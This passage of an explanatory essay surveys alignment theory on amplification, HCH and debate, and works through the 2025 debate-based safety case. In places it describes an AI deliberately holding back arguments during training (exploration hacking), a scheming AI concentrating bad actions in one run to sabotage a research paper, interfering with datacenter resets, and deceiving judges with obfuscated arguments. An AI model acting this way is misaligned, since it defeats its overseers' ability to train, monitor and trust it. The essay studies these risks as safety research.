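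Another commenter argued that choosing Bob is either good for the world, in which case there is no problem, or bad, in which case a rational judge won't do it unless Bob manipulates them. Collman answered that ignoring the question is sometimes right, which makes manipulation hard to detect because an irrelevant answer is no longer a clear sign that something has gone wrong. He was more than 99% confident that the issue arises in optimal play with human judges who care about consequences, but only about 70% confident that he hadn't missed an easy fix and that the issue couldn't safely be ignored. He did not claim that debate is unaligned in the limit, and he wrote that a system that always gave people the most useful information would be a good "problem" to have.

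Collman's argument shows that one can learn something about the optimum of debate without solving the whole game. But it doesn't give Hubinger's critics the reason they need to think the winning answer is safe. A third commenter expected optimal debaters to win by disabling or hijacking the judge's mind. He would have been more surprised if they offered anything like a plan, even a bogus one for a perpetual motion machine with a division by zero hidden in the proof, and more surprised still if the plan worked. Collman replied that he was describing what happens even if debate otherwise works and the judge comes to believe only true statements.

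## What the limit says about systems that can be built

Because real training stops short of the lowest possible loss, it matters in practice whether a model that almost matches HCH is also almost as safe.

### Near misses

Christiano thought imitative amplification had a big problem here. As training goes on, Hugh and his machine together become more capable, and at some point they may be too capable for any model of the size the team is training to match. The model can then only get close to Hugh's answers. A commenter on the January post, who had discussed this by email with Christiano, Hubinger and Saunders, reported Christiano's view that getting as close as possible to HCH wouldn't give good results unless "close" was defined in a rather sophisticated way.

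For example, suppose Hugh writes a forty-line proof and the loss depends on how well the model predicts his words. A small model may do best by copying the layout and most of the phrases. If it drops the "not" from a line saying that a number is not a multiple of 5, it gets only one word wrong but ruins the proof. A correct three-line proof would get a much higher loss because it shares few words with Hugh's. Approval-based training would favor the short proof. The commenter gave the capacity problem as one reason Christiano and Ought, a research organization that ran amplification experiments, had moved to approval-based training.

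The commenter suggested that Hugh could simplify his answers, as a teacher does for a child. He could make them harder until the model stopped learning, then make them easier again and try another way. Christiano had not replied. If this works, the model gets a target it can learn, but the target is Hugh's simplified answers, which may be far from what HCH would say.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, agreed that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as safe as the person. He doubted that anyone could get one, and thought that the kind of error determines how fast safety disappears as the imitation gets worse. A copy of Christiano that was exactly like him but five IQ points lower would be fairly safe. A copy that merely passes for human in conversation could have any defect that people can't detect. He compared this to asking for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is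 easy to check that the program solves them, but hard to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as use the computer's memory to send cellphone signals.

Amplification makes this worse because the next model imitates a person who is consulting imperfect copies. Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A Go program that beats the master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from his. So an AI capable of near-perfect imitation would already be powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer that could see some of the model's reasoning could keep imperfect copies from doing harmful optimization, even if they made many mistakes.

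Rare errors add up quickly in a tree. If each copy asks three questions and there are seven levels below the top, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 2,187 = 3,280 copies. Suppose each copy is faithful with probability 0.999, errors are independent, and nobody checks anything. The chance that all 3,280 are faithful is 0.999³²⁸⁰, or about 4%.

Checking helps a lot if the errors are independent. If three copies answer every question and the majority answer is used, the chance of a wrong majority is about three in a million, and the whole tree is right about 99% of the time. Checking doesn't help against the attacks that worried Christiano, because they mislead every copy in the same way. At the extreme, all the copies fail together or not at all. The tree is then entirely faithful 99.9% of the time, and in the other 0.1% every copy fails, so none of them can detect the problem.

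Hubinger later accepted Yudkowsky's objection to plain imitative amplification. He wrote that a model known only to behave like some person is clearly not safe to amplify and probably not safe to train, because it probably has some other goal that happens to produce similar behavior. He still thought that amplifying the actual person would very likely be safe. Developers would therefore need a model that is trying to imitate the amplified person and whose objective concerns only its own outputs, so that it has no reason to seize more computers to improve its imitation. HCH is still the target, but a low imitation loss is no longer enough evidence that a model is aiming at it.

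Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter are more optimistic. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

Cohen and Hutter then go through arguments to the contrary, most of which involve one part of the model taking control of the rest. One argument is that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, so it contains a part whose goal is accurate prediction, and this part takes over the world to get more resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices can't affect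 the outside world, so it has no reason to try.

This argument supports imitating one person better than it supports amplification. Nobody has observed a person with thousands of copies of themselves to consult, so the fact that no human has taken over the world is much weaker evidence about what a good imitation of that person would do. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the imitation is good, whereas Yudkowsky asked about imitations that aren't.

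### How powerful the optimum would be

In July 2020 Hubinger tried to work out how capable the optimal models would be. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses a standard way of sorting problems, by how the cost of solving them grows with the length of the question:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.
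- PSPACE contains those it can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than that, however long it takes.
- EXP contains those it can solve in a number of steps that grows exponentially.

Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is also in EXP. Hubinger assumed that Hugh can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, and put no limit on the model. A training method reaches a class if, for every problem in that class, Hugh has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. Irving and colleagues had already used this approach to show that debate reaches PSPACE.

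For imitative amplification, Hugh's strategy is to do one step of a computation and delegate the rest. Given a program that solves the problem with limited memory, Hugh receives a description of the program's entire memory and applies its rule once. If that step ends the computation, he reports the result. Otherwise, he sends the new description to his machine and gives the machine's reply as his own answer. An optimal model must therefore be right when one step remains, then also when two remain, and so on back to the start.

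Each Hugh does a small amount of copying, but the chain can be extremely long. A program with 100 bits of memory might go through all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible memory contents before it stops.

A commenter then sketched a way to reach EXP, and Hubinger, who had been working on a similar proof, published his within the month. A program in EXP may use more memory than Hugh can read, so he asks only what was in a particular place in memory at a particular step. He works out the answer from the answers to a few similar questions about the step before. Even an enormous step number takes few digits to write down. Approval-based amplification also reaches EXP, because Hugh can use his scores to turn it back into imitation, so the result gives imitation no advantage over approval.

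Hubinger's case for trusting HCH depended partly on telling the humans not to run arbitrary Turing machines, but in these proofs, running a Turing machine is all the humans do. Allowing Hugh to run only programs that he has checked wouldn't help much, because people want HCH mostly for problems that nobody knows how to write a program for. The proofs that HCH is powerful and the argument that it is aligned therefore rely on different instructions, and Hubinger doesn't show that any one set of instructions would make HCH both powerful and aligned.

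One reader raised a related objection, finding the proofs less convincing than the original proof for debate because nobody expects amplification to work by simulating Turing machines. The debate proof instead relies on two players narrowing down a disagreement, which is how debate is supposed to work in practice.

### Optimal models that nobody can build

Another commenter used the results to argue against relying on the optimum at all:

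1. We can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P.
2. Optimal models under amplification or debate would solve problems outside P.
3. So we can't build those optimal models.
4. The existing arguments that these methods are safe are about the optimal models.
5. So those arguments don't establish that any model we could build is safe.

The commenter noted that this assumes P does not contain all of PSPACE, which nobody has proved. The later result removes the need for that assumption in the case of amplification, because EXP is known to contain problems outside P. The argument against ordinary debate still needs the assumption.

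The first premise is too strong. Complexity classes describe how the computation a problem needs grows with the problem's size, so a machine can still solve short cases of very hard problems. One respondent pointed out that a person can solve small logic puzzles of a kind thought to lie outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, though multiplication is in P. The argument does show that no machine can match the optimum on questions of every length. But Hubinger's definition only requires the best answer to the questions a model receives, and a real model might manage that if nobody asks it anything too hard.

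The second premise depends on whether Hugh simulates programs. If he never does, a real machine may be able to reach the optimum. Forbidding him to simulate programs would therefore weaken the objection, but it would also remove the proof that HCH is powerful.

Another commenter replied that nobody will train a literally optimal model, but that it is still useful to know what one would do. Similarly, they trust a reinforcement learning algorithm more if someone has proved that it would find the best policy given unlimited computation and data. Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily carry over to real models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad for the methods. He thought it meant that researchers had to find guarantees that also hold away from the optimum.

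### Whether a safe optimum is worth looking for

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, distinguishes three levels of capability. The highest is what developers would get by training a system to be as capable as possible and ignoring alignment. The middle level is what an alignment method could achieve in theory, and the lowest is what it will achieve in practice. HCH is at most a guide to the middle level. Shlegeris doubts that this level comes close to the highest, because amplified humans can only use reasoning that people can break into parts they understand.

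Several things could widen the gap between theory and practice. Human feedback is hard to collect and check. The best way to build advanced AI might not fit a tree of questions, for instance if it involves simulating evolution. Even an aligned amplified system might fail to find the rare inputs on which a model misbehaves. Shlegeris estimated about a 30% chance that someone finds a method that clearly solves most of these problems before human-level AI. Rohin Shah added that even if amplified humans were as capable as the unaligned system, basic amplification would guarantee good behavior only on average, over questions like those in training.

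Alex Turner would give up the search for a safe optimum. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he considers an agent whose training objective is how many diamonds a smart person expects its plans to produce. If the agent fully adopts this objective, it cares about the person's estimate, not diamonds, so a plan that fools the person scores as well as one that works. Turner is 95% confident that objectives like this will have such loopholes. He says nobody knows a safe objective for any real task, even copying a single strawberry and then doing nothing.

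Turner compares the loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. He would use the loss to shape an agent that cares about the diamonds themselves. Imitation is less exposed to his objection than the diamond scheme, because Hugh writes his answer without seeing the model's, so the model gains nothing by trying to impress him. But Turner's approach requires developers to predict how a given loss will shape a network, and he offers no test for this as simple as Hubinger's.

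How risky that is may depend on whether alignment is a security problem, in which the AI is an adversary, or a search for kinds of training that reliably lead to good behavior. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raised this question in an October 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, and said that we don't know the answer. Turner's approach fits the second possibility better. If alignment is a security problem, developers need an argument that holds even if the model is looking for ways around it.

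### The 2025 safety case for debate

Irving's institute had already sketched such an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works on a question for about 12 hours in a datacenter with no outside connection, then sends out a paper, and the developers reset the datacenter. They would have to show that:

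1. Training came close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

Buhl and colleagues call this kind of argument, in which high performance in training implies approximate alignment, an asymptotic guarantee. In UK AISI's forum version of the sketch, they write that debate is supposed to solve outer alignment, and that continued training during use is supposed to solve inner alignment well enough for settings where a few mistakes do little damage. They don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques.

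#### Getting close to equilibrium

Hubinger's test assumes perfect training, while Buhl and colleagues want evidence that actual training came close to it. Developers can see when a model has stopped improving, but it may have stopped somewhere worse than the best equilibrium. It may even have done so deliberately through exploration hacking, which means never trying certain winning arguments so that training can't reinforce them. Developers could check for this by freezing one debater, Alice, and continuing to train her opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.

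Nobody yet knows how to reliably rule out exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say they treat it as the main danger mostly on a hunch, and they leave the space for evidence blank.

#### Errors near equilibrium

The model that told clients to hide income at a loss of 0.10 showed that models near a safe optimum can be dangerous. The second claim is meant to rule this out. Its ideal is a full tree of every argument and counterargument, with humans judging every branch. This tree is to debate what HCH is to amplification, while an actual debate follows only one branch. Irving asks separately whether every slightly altered version of the full tree is safe and whether training for debate produces one of those versions. If human judges are systematically biased, some of those versions may be unsafe, however well training goes.

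The main obstacle to the second is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes and Alice claims that it is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that she is wrong. To support her claim, she divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but to find it Bob, the other debater, would have to factor the number, which neither of them can do.

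*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the original theory avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules instead. Alice still makes the subclaims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one of Bob's estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimate was.

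If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick within that subclaim, the error falls to at most 0.01, so she gains very little by hiding a flaw.

They prove that near equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if she can answer all the subclaims herself and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. The number ρ measures this stability. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of studies favor a drug, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

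The theorem provides the kind of guarantee that Hubinger said was missing in 2020, but only in a small region around the optimum. For an argument d levels deep, it requires that neither debater could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy, and that each condition fail on at most that fraction of questions. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 3, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but both bounds are 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, in a game with payoffs between −1 and 1. Each further level divides them by four.

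The method is supposed to reject unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. An earlier version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the authors found and fixed. The July 2026 version has the corrected proof.

The proof also treats human judgment as a black box that we can question but not look inside. Irving has argued that results about human oversight generally need this property. One theorem shows that a single untrusted AI could convince a limited checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but it requires rewriting the problem as algebra, which nobody can do with human judgment. The result also holds for black-box judges when two AIs debate each other.

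No one has proved that real research questions have stable arguments or that judges reward correct answers, and Collman's argument about irrelevant but valuable answers casts doubt on the second assumption. Alice could also change the meaning of a word from one subclaim to the next, and the judge, who sees only the last subclaim, wouldn't notice. In experiments, debate has helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but this benefit hasn't carried over to cases where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

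Researchers have also started to study how much work debate requires of the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) quantify this in *Debate is efficient with your time* as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. But UK AISI's research agenda in *Computational Complexity Theory* still includes the questions of when oversight methods have desirable equilibria and how to bound their errors.

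#### Errors after training

Hubinger's limit assumes good performance after training as well. Buhl and colleagues replace this assumption with a procedure in which every answer and action of the deployed model goes to a debate, and the developers keep retraining the model on the results. A model that starts to behave differently after release then loses reward when the debate catches the change. Retraining can't undo harm the model has already done, so the procedure is enough only if a few bad actions can't do much damage.

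For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every bad action does as much harm as possible, then argue that the AI would still need many of them in one run to get a false paper past the checks. Suppose the AI takes 200 actions per run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage needs at least ten bad ones. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of sabotage in a run is about one in 25,000.

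However, a scheming AI would not spread its errors out at random. An average error rate of 1% over 100 runs allows 200 bad actions, enough to make every action in one run bad. Resetting the datacenter is supposed to prevent the AI from coordinating its runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the AI might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

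They also expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems won't be in low-stakes settings. If a single action can be catastrophic, retraining comes too late, and developers again need to know how a model will behave in situations it didn't face in training.
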